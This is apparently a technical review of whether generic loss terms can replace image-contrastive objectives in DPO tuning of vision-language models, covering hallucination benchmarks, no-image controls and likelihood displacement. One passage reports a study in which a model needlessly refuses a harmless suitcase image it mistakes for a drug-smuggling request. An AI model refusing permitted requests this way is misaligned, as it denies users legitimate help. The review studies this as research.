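# Can generic regularisers replace image-perturbation objectives in vision-language preference tuning?

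## Preference tuning of vision-language models and how hallucination is scored

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. These models are known to hallucinate, meaning that they describe things the image does not contain. One common remedy is preference tuning, a stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers. Many recent versions add a loss term that compares the real image with an altered one. It is unclear whether general-purpose terms borrowed from text-only training would work as well.

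### How an image enters a language model

Most open vision-language models join two networks that were first trained separately. An image encoder turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors. A small connecting layer projects those vectors into the space in which the language model represents words, and the language model processes them together with the question. LLaVA, an open model from which many of the experiments start, uses the encoder of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The version that Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* uses a single linear map as the connecting layer. The model generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the image vectors, the question and the tokens already generated.

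This arrangement does not guarantee that the image vectors have much influence on the output. The language model was trained on far more text than the combined model was on images. Sun and colleagues contrast LLaVA's 150,000 synthetic dialogues about images with the more than 100 million examples in Flan, a text-only instruction collection.

A visual hallucination is a statement in the answer that the image does not support. In one test, Sun and colleagues showed LLaVA a photograph of plain toast and asked whether the jam on the bread was strawberry. LLaVA answered yes. Jam, bread and strawberry appear together so often in writing that "yes" is a likely answer even without the image. An answer that the words alone make likely is called a language prior.

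Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, measured the effect by training one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone, then checking which model's predictions a captioning system's errors resembled. One system wrote "a plate of food with broccoli and a fork" where there was no fork. The words-only model ranked "fork" first, while the image-only model's top guesses were bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. The tested systems that hallucinated more tended to make errors resembling the words-only model's predictions. These were small captioning networks, and the finding is a correlation, but it explains why many researchers expect a solution to involve the image explicitly.

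Annotators for *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) corrected hallucinations in about 1,400 model answers. Of the corrections, 41.2% concerned objects, 20.3% positions, 16.5% numbers and 10.0% attributes such as colour. A benchmark that counts only objects therefore misses more than half of what they corrected.

### From a preference pair to a loss

Ordinary supervised tuning shows the model only good answers. Sun and colleagues argue that this can teach the model to guess, because whoever writes the target answer does not know what the model can detect in the image, so the model learns to state details it cannot detect. A preference pair adds a counterexample by giving two answers to the same image and question, one marked preferred (chosen) and one rejected.

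Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, turns such pairs into a loss. Write $x$ for the whole input, here an image $m$ and a question $q$; write $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that every answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference:

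$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Next comes the goal of the tuning: a model $\pi$ that earns high reward without straying far from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before tuning. A constant $\beta$ sets the price of straying. This problem has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

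where $Z(x)$ is the normalising term that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it far too expensive to compute. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Now put this back into the Bradley-Terry formula, which contains only a difference of rewards. Both answers share the input $x$, so both rewards carry the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. What remains of each reward is the implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, with $\pi_\theta$ the model in training. The DPO loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded preference:

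$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big).$$

For example, let $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting. Suppose tuning raises the chosen answer's log-probability from −40 under the reference model to −38, and lowers the rejected answer's from −42 to −47. The implicit rewards are $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$ and $0.1 \times (-5) = -0.5$, and the gap is 0.7. Then $\sigma(0.7) \approx 0.668$ and the loss is $-\ln 0.668 \approx 0.40$. Before tuning, both rewards were zero and the loss was $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Log-probability changes of −3 and −10 would give the same gap and loss, but the chosen answer would be about twenty times less likely than before tuning. This drop in the chosen answer's likelihood is called likelihood displacement.

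The gradient raises the likelihood of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, weighted by $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$. The weight is 0.5 at the start and about 0.33 in the example, so pairs the model already orders correctly count for less. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can make the language model degenerate.

$Z$ cancels because the two rewards share an input. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* that if the rewards instead concern one answer under two different images, $m_w$ and $m_l$, subtracting them leaves a remainder, $c = \beta \log Z(m_w,q) - \beta \log Z(m_l,q)$. Methods that compare images in this way generally drop $c$. Liu and colleagues treat it as a constant during training, in which case dropping it changes the weight of each example's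 update but not the direction. For instance, if the two rewards are equal apart from $c$, and $c = 1$, the weight should be 0.27, but the simplified loss makes it 0.5. Experiments are needed to show whether this gap in the derivation matters in practice.

### Where the image can make a difference

Every term of the DPO loss includes the image as part of $x$, which should teach the model which answer suits the image. But the loss falls whenever the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, and the model can learn to do this from differences in the text alone. In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) obtained about the same benchmark score after removing every image from the preference data. Training may therefore need an addition that makes the model use the image, and this can go in two places.

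The first is the loss. An image-contrastive term holds the answer fixed and rewards the model for finding it more likely with the real image than with an altered one:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(m_w,q,y_w) - \hat r(m_l,q,y_w)\big).$$

Here $m_w$ is the original picture and $m_l$ might be a crop of it, a noisy copy or a different picture altogether.

Preference pairs can also be built to make training depend on the image, without changing the loss. Yu and colleagues split the difference between a chosen and a rejected answer into three parts: the behaviour people want, shallow habits that happen to go with it (such as certain favoured words), and random variation in phrasing. Their annotators rewrote only the false segments of a model's answer, which removes most of the difference in habits and phrasing. The difference that remains can be judged only by looking at the image. Other methods aim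 for the same effect without annotators. BPO, one of the methods that Liu and colleagues review, uses the model's answer to a distorted version of the image as the rejected answer.

Or the image may have no special role anywhere. AMP, another method in that review, takes answers from models of several sizes and assumes that the larger model's answer is the better one. That ranking involves no check against the picture. Many additions to the loss are equally indifferent to it. An anchor, for example, penalises the model when the chosen answer's implicit reward falls below a set value $\delta$, usually zero:

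$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \delta\big).$$

The anchor is a generic term, meaning that it would have the same form for a text-only model, because it never changes or compares inputs. It can still be used with carefully built preference pairs, in which case the procedure as a whole depends on the image through the data. A good result for DPO plus an anchor is therefore weak evidence about the loss until one knows where the pairs came from.

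### The benchmarks

The oldest measure still in wide use is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), from Rohrbach and colleagues. It relies on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object, and it has two forms:

$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}.$$

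Lower scores are better on both measures. Suppose a caption describes a woman talking on a phone while sitting on a bench, but the image has no bench. One of the three mentioned objects is invented, so the caption scores 1 on the first measure and 0.33 on the second. Both measures are still in use, and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) reports them for detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens.

Object HalBench applies the two rates to long answers. In Yu and colleagues' version, which most later work follows, the model describes 300 COCO images in response to eight differently worded prompts, and ChatGPT extracts the objects from each description. The response-level rate is the share of answers that contain an invented object, counting only answers that name at least one COCO object. The mention-level rate is the share of object mentions that are invented. Neither rate counts invented objects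 outside COCO's 80 categories, or wrong colours and positions.

MMHalBench covers more kinds of error with far fewer items. Its 96 open-ended questions span eight types, including counting, spatial relations, comparisons and questions about objects that are not in the image. Sun and colleagues built it from questions on which an early LLaVA model hallucinated. GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 6 without seeing the image, using a list of the objects in it and a human-written answer. A rating of 3 or higher means no hallucination, and within each half of the scale, more informative answers score higher. Papers report the average score (higher is better) and the hallucination rate (lower is better).

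The score can rise without the hallucination rate falling. When Sun and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to their 7-billion-parameter model, the score rose from 1.76 to 2.05 while the hallucination rate went from 0.67 to 0.68, so the gain was in informativeness. GPT-4's reliability as a judge is also open to doubt. Sun and colleagues found that it agreed with people in 94% of cases on two models, but Yu and colleagues judged it unreliable at detecting hallucinations, because the object lists are incomplete, and used human raters for the rate. Small differences on this benchmark are also unreliable because, with 96 questions, a rate near one half has a standard error of about five percentage points.

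*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) does not use a language-model judge. Its generative part has the model describe 1,004 images and compares the objects it names with an annotated list. *Attention Reallocation* (2025) sets out the four measures: a variant of CHAIR; Hal, the share of answers with a hallucination; Cog, the overlap between the hallucinated objects and a list of objects people would be likely to imagine in the scene; and Cover, the share of the objects in the image that the answer mentions. Lower is better for the first three, and higher is better for Cover. A separate part uses yes/no questions about objects' existence, attributes and relations, scored by accuracy and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), both better when higher.

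POPE consists of yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) proposed it because caption-based scores shift with the wording of the instruction and favour short captions. Half the questions concern objects that are present. The absent objects are drawn at random, from common objects, or from objects that often accompany those in the picture. The last setting, called adversarial, tests the language prior most directly. The full benchmark has 27,000 questions over three image collections, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025). Researchers were still using POPE in September 2026 (*Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*, 2026). Higher accuracy and F1 are better, but F1 can mislead because a model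 that says "yes" to everything has an F1 of 67% with an accuracy of only 50%. Sun and colleagues found that a model's yes/no answers sometimes disagree with its own detailed descriptions, so a gain on POPE does not establish a gain in captions.

*HallusionBench* (2023) introduced a harder set of 1,129 questions about 346 figures, including charts, maps and optical illusions, arranged in 455 control pairs. Some figures are edited versions of others, and *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) describes how true and falsified variants test for consistency. When an edit reverses the correct answer, a model that uses only the question text can answer correctly for at most one of the two figures. *HallusionBench* measures accuracy by question, by figure and over all prompts.

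The table gives the directions together with scores for one untuned model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, as two research groups measured them.

| Benchmark | Measure | Better | Wang and colleagues (*MDPO*) | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench | Answers with an invented object | Lower | 54.7% | 56.5% |
| Object HalBench | Mentions that are invented | Lower | 15.9% | 27.9% |
| MMHalBench | Score, 0 to 6 | Higher | 2.19 | 2.26 |
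| MMHalBench | Hallucination rate | Lower | 57% | 56.2% |
| AMBER, descriptions | CHAIR variant | Lower | 7.4% | – |
| AMBER, descriptions | Hal | Lower | 34.7% | – |
| AMBER, descriptions | Cog | Lower | 4.1% | – |
| AMBER, descriptions | Object coverage | Higher | 51.8% | – |
| AMBER, yes/no | Accuracy / F1 | Higher | – | 71.8% / 74.5% |
| POPE | Accuracy / F1 | Higher | – | – |
| HallusionBench | By question / by figure / overall | Higher | – | 3.95% / 11.56% / 41.71% |

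The groups report nearly the same score in the first row but differ by 12 points in the second, for the same model and nominally the same test. For many tuning methods, the reported improvement is smaller than that. Choosing between two objectives therefore requires comparing them within one study rather than across papers.

### What counts as a match

A test of this question uses one base model and one set of preference pairs. One copy of the model is tuned with DPO plus an image-contrastive term, another with DPO plus a generic term, and both are scored against the untuned model. The generic term matches the image-contrastive term if it reduces hallucination by as much without a loss of object coverage. Coverage matters because a model that names fewer objects has fewer chances to invent one, which is why *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*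 (2025) reports recall alongside CHAIR.

Self-generated pairs, whose answers come from the model being tuned or from corrections to its answers, need a slightly different test. Because the pairs themselves are under study, the test has to hold the base model, images and questions fixed instead of the pairs. The comparison is still with a run that uses an image-contrastive term. Beating plain DPO is easier, and a method can do so while still performing well below the image-contrastive run.

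## Testing whether preference tuning used the image

The case for image-contrastive terms starts from Wang and colleagues' 2024 run without images. That experiment was small, and its result has several possible explanations. If one of them is correct, the remedy would be better preference pairs instead of a new loss.

### The no-image control

The control needs two copies of one model. Both train on the same preference pairs with the same settings, but for the second copy the experimenter deletes every image, so the loss becomes

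$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(q,y_w) - \hat r(q,y_l)\big).$$

The frozen reference model also receives no images while the second copy is trained, because the implicit reward compares the two models on the same input. Both copies then answer the same benchmark questions with the images included. Any gain in the second copy comes from training on questions and answers alone. If the first copy scores no higher than the second, training with images had no benefit that this benchmark could detect.

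Wang and colleagues ran the control on Bunny-v1.0-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that joins the SigLIP image encoder to the Phi-2 language model. They trained for three epochs with $\beta = 0.1$ on 10,000 pairs from Silkie, which has 80,000 pairs with answers from 12 vision-language models. On MMHalBench, the copy tuned without images scored about the same as the ordinary DPO copy, or slightly higher. They call this unconditional preference, meaning that the model learns which answer is better without conditioning on the image.

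However, ordinary DPO had gained little to begin with. It raised Bunny's score from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6 and lowered the hallucination rate from 58% to 56%, a difference of about two questions out of 96. If single ratings have a standard deviation of about 2 points, which is plausible on this scale, the average has a standard error of about 0.2, which is larger than the gain. The gain also came entirely from questions about the environment, where the score rose from 2.25 to 4.25, while the average over the other seven types fell from 2.10 to 2.00. Two runs would also end with similar scores if the model learned almost nothing in either.

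The no-image control would be more informative on a benchmark where DPO clearly helps. AMBER is a candidate because, on its 1,004 images, ordinary DPO cut the share of Bunny's descriptions containing a hallucination from 64.9% to 58.9%. Wang and colleagues report the no-image result only for MMHalBench.

Two further results support their interpretation. In the first, they varied the number of training pairs. Their own method, mDPO, which adds an image-contrastive term and an anchor to DPO, improved with more data, and ordinary DPO did not. One would expect this if a model soon learns all it can from the textual differences between good and bad answers. But this result is for one small model on MMHalBench. In figures that Wang and colleagues list for reference, DPO on all 80,000 Silkie pairs lowered the share of Qwen-VL-Chat's answers with an invented object from 36.0% to 25.3% on Object HalBench.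 So DPO on this collection can reduce hallucination in another model, but the comparison does not show how much the extra pairs contributed.

The second result comes from the MMHalBench false-premise questions, which are about something that is not in the image. Untuned Bunny scored 0.83 out of 6 on them, compared with 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. The mDPO score is the most suggestive number in the paper, since a model has to check the picture to know that the premise is false. A general habit of contradicting the user could also raise the score, but it should then lower the model's scores on other question types, and mDPO beat DPO on five of the other seven. Still, there are only 12 false-premise questions, and they account for about half of mDPO's overall lead over DPO (0.33 of 0.68 points). The anchor may also have contributed, and only a test of the separate components can settle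 that.

### Altering the image after tuning

A second kind of test leaves the training unchanged and alters the image when the tuned model answers. In *Modality-Fair Preference Optimization for Trustworthy MLLM Alignment*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added diffusion noise to the images shown to a preference-tuned LLaVA-v1.5. This noise is random variation applied in repeated steps until the content is badly degraded. Accuracy fell by only 9% across 100 images, and they conclude that the model relies on memorised text preferences.

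That conclusion needs two more numbers, which Jiang and colleagues don't report. The first is how much accuracy untuned LLaVA-v1.5 loses when noise is added to the image. If it also loses 9%, the tuning did not cause the problem. The second is the accuracy of a model given no image. Suppose the questions are yes/no and guessing gets half of them right. A fall from 60% to 51% would then mean that the noise removed nearly everything the image contributed, while a fall from 90% to 81% would mean that most of it survived.

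The published version of the study (2025) adds maps of the model's attention, which fell mostly on the surroundings rather than the object in question. *Stop learning it all to mitigate visual hallucination* (Yoon, Song and Park, 2025) also uses attention maps to argue that preference learning risks overfitting to text. Because such maps show how the model weights parts of its input, but not whether its answer would change if the image did, they are weaker evidence than tests that change the image.

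Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization*, did change the image, though in a study of safety. One of their prompts asks how to transport "these items" from the Mexican border to the United States. With a picture of drugs, the model rightly refuses. With a picture of a suitcase, it refuses again. They took ten unsafe prompts that the model handled correctly and replaced each image with a harmless one, and the pass rate fell by 50%. They call this modality cheating, and it motivates their method, which adds answers generated without the image as extra rejected answers. (It is a different method from the BPO described above.)

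Ten prompts is a very small sample, and the error is needless refusal, not hallucination. More importantly, Li, Yang and colleagues tested the model before preference tuning, so their result cannot show that DPO weakens the use of images. If anything, it suggests that the model already tended to neglect images, so the missing before-tuning figure in the noise test matters more.

### Few replications

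No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the no-image run on a more recent model or done preference tuning with swapped images. The direct evidence still comes from one 3-billion-parameter model, one set of preference pairs and one benchmark with 96 questions. Later work nevertheless tends to cite the 2024 result as settled. For example, *Same Semantics, Different Paths* (2026), a study of models that read text rendered as pictures, cites it as showing that models may ignore visual input and rely mainly on text.

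Training with swapped images would be a clearer test than repeating the original run without images. Deleting the images also changes the form of the input, so the model trains on text alone and then has to answer questions about pictures. Swapping keeps the form and breaks only the connection between picture and answer. If DPO uses the image, the swapped run should score worse than the ordinary one, because the model has learned false associations. Otherwise, the two runs should score equally well.

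*Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) shows how to build the image-swap control, although it evaluates finished models rather than tuning them. The models saw each word with an image and rated how concrete or easy to picture the word was. The control shuffled the images among the words and kept the words, prompts and overall set of images the same. Shuffled images generally produced larger errors than a blank image or no image, so testing with a wrong image cannot replace testing with a missing one, or vice versa.

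An intermediate version of the test keeps the correct image but corrupts it. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) trained ordinary DPO on corrupted images to separate the effect of its image-comparing loss from the effect of seeing more corrupted images. The same set-up could show how much visual detail DPO needs in training.

### Three explanations for equal scores

If a larger study confirms that scores are equal with and without images, there are three possible explanations. DPO may have failed to use information in the images. The pairs may have been so easy to tell apart from their text that the images were unnecessary. Or the benchmark may reward caution, which a model can learn without images. The table lists the expected results of three further controls in each case.

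| Explanation | Text-only classifier on the pairs | Reward margin after swapping the image | Gain from tuning on noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO did not use the image | Much less accurate than a classifier with images | Unchanged | Remains |
| The text gives away the preferred answer | About as accurate as a classifier with images | Unchanged | Remains |
| Caution raises the score | Either result is possible | Falls, if the run with images learned from them | Remains on this benchmark but shrinks where caution does not help |

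**The reward margin.** The margin is the difference between the two implicit rewards, $M(m) = \hat r(m,q,y_w) - \hat r(m,q,y_l)$. Suppose that tuning made no use of the image. It then shifted the log-probability of each answer by an amount $g(q,y)$ that depends only on the words:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid m,q) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m,q) + g(q,y) - \log Z'(m,q),$$

where $Z'$ is a normalising term. It cancels in the margin, as $Z$ does in DPO, which leaves

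$$M(m) = \beta\,\big(g(q,y_w) - g(q,y_l)\big),$$

which is the same for every image. If the margin is 0.7 with the real picture and 0.7 with a swapped one, the learned preference is purely textual. If it drops to 0.1 with the swapped picture, most of the preference depends on the image.

The reference model's use of the image cancels in this calculation, so an unchanged margin means that tuning did not increase the model's use of the image. The tuned model may still use the image as much as it did before tuning. The noise test instead measures the finished model's total use of the image, whichever stage of training it came from.

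Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) made the closest published measurement in *Context Blindness in DPO*, using LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-Instruct-2B. Their training examples include a caption as well as the image, and they measured how much the margin changes when the caption is removed. The change was close to zero under DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and RDPO. Across the models compared, a larger change was associated with less hallucination on Object HalBench and AMBER.

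But the model still had the image, and a caption mostly repeats what the image shows, so a model that interprets images well might also have a margin that hardly depends on the caption. Their results also give a reason not to rely on the margin alone. On the same pairs, LLaVA-v1.5-7B invented an object in 27.4% of its Object HalBench answers after DPO without captions, and in 5.9% after DPO with them. The captions greatly affected what the model learned, even though the margin was nearly insensitive to them. A margin test on images should therefore accompany a no-image run rather than replace it.

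**A text-only classifier.** The evidence here is much better. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models, which score answers, on three sets of preference pairs. They built the models from InternVL2-8B by replacing its word-prediction layer with one that outputs a single number, and trained them with the Bradley-Terry loss, on which DPO is also based. They removed the images in training, testing or both. The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs that each version ranked correctly, where chance is 50%.

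| Images available in | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| Neither | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| Training only | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |
| Testing only | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |

The pairs in the no-image experiment come from VLFeedback, the collection released with the Silkie paper. On this collection, the images add 1.7 percentage points. A model can learn nearly all of the recorded preferences from the text, so we should expect similar scores with and without images, even from a loss that would train the model to use the image if the text were not enough.

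The result for RLHF-V is more surprising because Yu and colleagues designed these pairs to differ only in details that can be checked against the image. A model without images still picks the corrected answer 85.5% of the time. Length explains part of this, since the chosen answer is longer in 67.8% of the pairs, but accuracy fell only slightly when Li, Wen and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test sets. POVID's rejected answers are made by inserting hallucinations into correct ones. This often adds description that the question did not ask for, and the model can learn to score that description lower without being able to check whether it is true.

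These textual cues do not transfer well to other datasets. Reward models trained with images averaged 91.4% on test pairs from their own dataset and 68.1% on pairs from the other two. Li, Wen and colleagues then split the unfamiliar pairs by whether a text-only model ranked them correctly. The models trained with images were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong than on those it got right. So the models trained with images had learned much the same cues as the text-only model.

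That a classifier can sort the pairs by text does not prove that DPO did so, and a DPO run on the remaining hard pairs might still make poor use of the image. But the classifier results weaken Wang and colleagues' inference from their control that the loss was at fault and not just the data. Testing the loss requires pairs whose text does not reveal the preferred answer. Liu and colleagues build something close to this by asking the same question about two similar images and generating an answer for each. Each answer is the correct one for its own image and the wrong one for the other, so the wording alone cannot identify the preferred answer. If a no-image run on such pairs matched ordinary DPO, the data would be much harder to blame.

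*P$^2$-DPO* (2026) reaches a similar diagnosis through theory. It measures how much the visual features help predict an answer once the prompt is known. It argues that the parts of the model that handle vision get a stronger training signal from pairs in which the chosen answer depends on the image far more than the rejected one does, and a weaker signal from correcting an answer's text afterwards. This is another proposal to change the pairs.

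A model that gave truthful but uninformative answers to every MMHalBench question would average 3, above mDPO's 2.96, because 3 is the lowest rating for an answer without a hallucination. A model can learn to make fewer definite claims, or to write shorter answers, without seeing any training images. This cannot have mattered much for ordinary DPO in the Bunny experiment, because its hallucination rate fell by only two points, but it could easily explain part of a larger gain.

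The test measures accuracy on clean and noisy images before and after tuning, scoring every answer against the original picture. Suppose a model gets 70% on clean images and 62% on noisy ones before tuning. If it gets 78% and 70% afterwards, the gain is the same on both and so does not depend on seeing the picture clearly. If it gets 78% and 62%, the gain depends on the image. The questions should have as many "yes" as "no" answers, as in POPE, so that answering "no" more often does not raise the score by itself. Jiang and colleagues already have the two after-tuning measurements and can get the other two by running the untuned model on the same 100 images, with no further training.

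## Keeping the preferred answer likely: anchors, likelihood terms and weaker penalties

DPO's loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, whether or not the task involves images. Most remedies for this likelihood displacement come from work on text-only models, and most are generic loss terms. If displacement partly explains why tuned vision-language models hallucinate, one of these remedies might replace an image-contrastive term.

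### Why the chosen answer becomes less likely

Lowering the rejected answer's probability is often the easiest way to widen the gap, because the loss uses log probabilities. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, plot the loss for a reference model that gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected answer 0.1. Cutting the rejected answer's probability to 0.05 widens the log gap by 0.69, while the chosen answer's probability would have to double to 0.8 to have the same effect. As the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, so does the loss, almost regardless of what happens to the chosen answer.

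The chosen answer's probability falls too because the same network produces both answers. Suppose the chosen answer is "A dog sits on a red sofa beside a lamp" and the rejected answer has "blue" instead of "red". The words before the colour have the same context in both answers, so they add the same amount to each log-probability and cancel when one is subtracted from the other. The words after the colour have different contexts, so training makes "sofa beside a lamp" more likely after "red" and less likely after "blue". But the network's internal state is nearly the same after either colour, so each update partly undoes the other. If the downward update is larger, the correct word "sofa" becomes less likely in both answers.

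For a small training step, the effect is easy to calculate. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. A DPO step moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$, so, up to a common positive factor,

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l) \propto g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2.$$

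The gap changes by $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, but the chosen answer loses probability whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ is greater than $\|g_w\|^2$. For example, if $\|g_w\|^2 = 4$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 9$ and $g_w \cdot g_l = 5$, the chosen answer's log-probability changes by −1 and the rejected answer's by −4, so the gap widens by 3 even though both answers become less likely.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, derive a score of the same form from the network's hidden vectors. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of those vectors over the positions in the chosen and rejected answers, the score is $H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$. They trained text-only models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. The chosen answers lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in sets with low scores. Edit distance, which measures how much the wording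 differs, did not predict the loss. So the loss depends on how similar the two answers are inside the network, and the usual explanation, that they share many tokens, is only roughly right.

Length also affects the score. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer is often longer than the chosen one. This could matter for POVID, whose rejected answers often contain extra description, but Razin and colleagues tested only text models.

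Razin and colleagues found displacement even when they trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. They call displacement catastrophic when probability moves to answers with a different or opposite meaning, and benign when it moves to equally good answers, such as the same word with a space in front.

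### Whether displacement causes visual hallucination

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ACPO* that displacement is a primary cause of hallucination in vision-language models. In their account, the image-dependent words in a correct answer lose probability to whatever the language prior favours. They call this visual anchor collapse.

Wang and colleagues observed that the chosen answer's likelihood often falls during DPO training of vision-language models. Huang and colleagues tracked the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers while training InternVL3, a family of open vision-language models. Under DPO, the chosen reward rose briefly and then declined to about +2, while the rejected reward fell to about −25. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 86.89 on POPE after DPO, compared with 88.48 before.

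But a reward of +2 is still above the reference model's reward of zero. With $\beta = 0.1$, it means that the log-probability of the chosen answer is 20 higher than before tuning. Razin and colleagues define displacement by comparing the model before and after training, so by their definition that run shows none on average. The chosen answers lost only part of an earlier gain. The fall on POPE therefore needs another explanation, or at least a weaker version of this one, in which a decline from the peak is enough to lower the score.

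The other methods in the same study do not support a simple link between chosen reward and hallucination either. IPO, a loss described below, barely changed the chosen reward. On POPE, it scored higher than DPO with the 14-billion-parameter model (88.71) and lower with the 8-billion-parameter model (85.57 compared with 86.85). If avoiding hallucination depended on a high chosen reward, IPO should have done worse than DPO at both sizes.

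The claim about where the lost probability goes is an inference. Huang and colleagues report rewards only for the two recorded answers, but the argument depends on a third answer that sounds plausible and is wrong about the image. A direct test would be to write such an answer for each training image, for example by mentioning a fork on a plate that has none, and record its log-probability throughout training. If the explanation is right, that log-probability should rise as the chosen answer's falls.

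Results from text show that such a shift is possible. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so making the rejected refusal less likely made refusals in general less likely. A visual counterpart would be a pair of mostly accurate descriptions that differ in one detail. However, Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general performance, which suggests that displacement is often harmless.

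### Anchors and log-likelihood terms

The most direct remedy is to add a term that depends only on the chosen answer. *MDPO*'s anchor, $-\log\sigma(\hat r(x,y_w) - \delta)$ with $\delta = 0$, has the same weight in the total loss as the DPO term. In the earlier worked example, log-probability changes of +2 for the chosen answer and −5 for the rejected one produced the same DPO loss, about 0.40, as changes of −3 and −10. The anchor separates the two cases by adding 0.60 in the first, where the chosen reward is +0.2, and 0.85 in the second, where it is −0.3, for totals of 1.00 and 1.26.

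The anchor continues to raise the chosen answer's likelihood well after that answer has passed the reference level. Its gradient has the weight $\sigma(\delta - \hat r(x,y_w))$, which is 0.5 at a reward of zero and still 0.45 at +0.2. The anchor can also raise the rejected answer's likelihood. At the start of training, the DPO and anchor terms have equal weight, so the step direction becomes $2g_w - g_l$. With the numbers used above, the chosen answer then changes by +3 and the rejected answer by +1, so the gap widens by 2 instead of the 3 under DPO alone.

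Wang and colleagues also tried anchors in the opposite direction, which push a reward below zero:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\delta - \hat r(m_w,q,y_l)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad -\log\sigma\big(\delta - \hat r(m_l,q,y_w)\big).$$

The left-hand term lowers the likelihood of the rejected answer. The right-hand term lowers the likelihood of the chosen answer when the model sees the altered image, so it is not generic. Wang and colleagues tested both on Bunny in the full method, including its image-contrastive term. The MMHalBench score was 2.96 with the ordinary anchor, 2.98 with the rejected-answer anchor added, and 2.85 with both added. They conclude that the extra anchors bring no obvious improvement. The anchors seem to have done harm on Object HalBench, where the share of answers with an invented object rose from 27.0% to 29.3% with the rejected-answer anchor and 34.7% with both. One possible reason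 is that both terms penalise some true statements, since a rejected answer is usually correct in part and a cropped picture still supports part of the chosen answer.

Adding only the ordinary anchor to DPO, without the image-contrastive term, had a modest effect, lowering Bunny's rate on the same benchmark from 44.3% to 40.3%. Later work has adopted the anchor with little change. *Seeing Through the Chain* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and removing it raised the share of captions with an invented object from 35.3% to 37.7%.

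A log-likelihood term is older and simpler. It adds ordinary supervised training on the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

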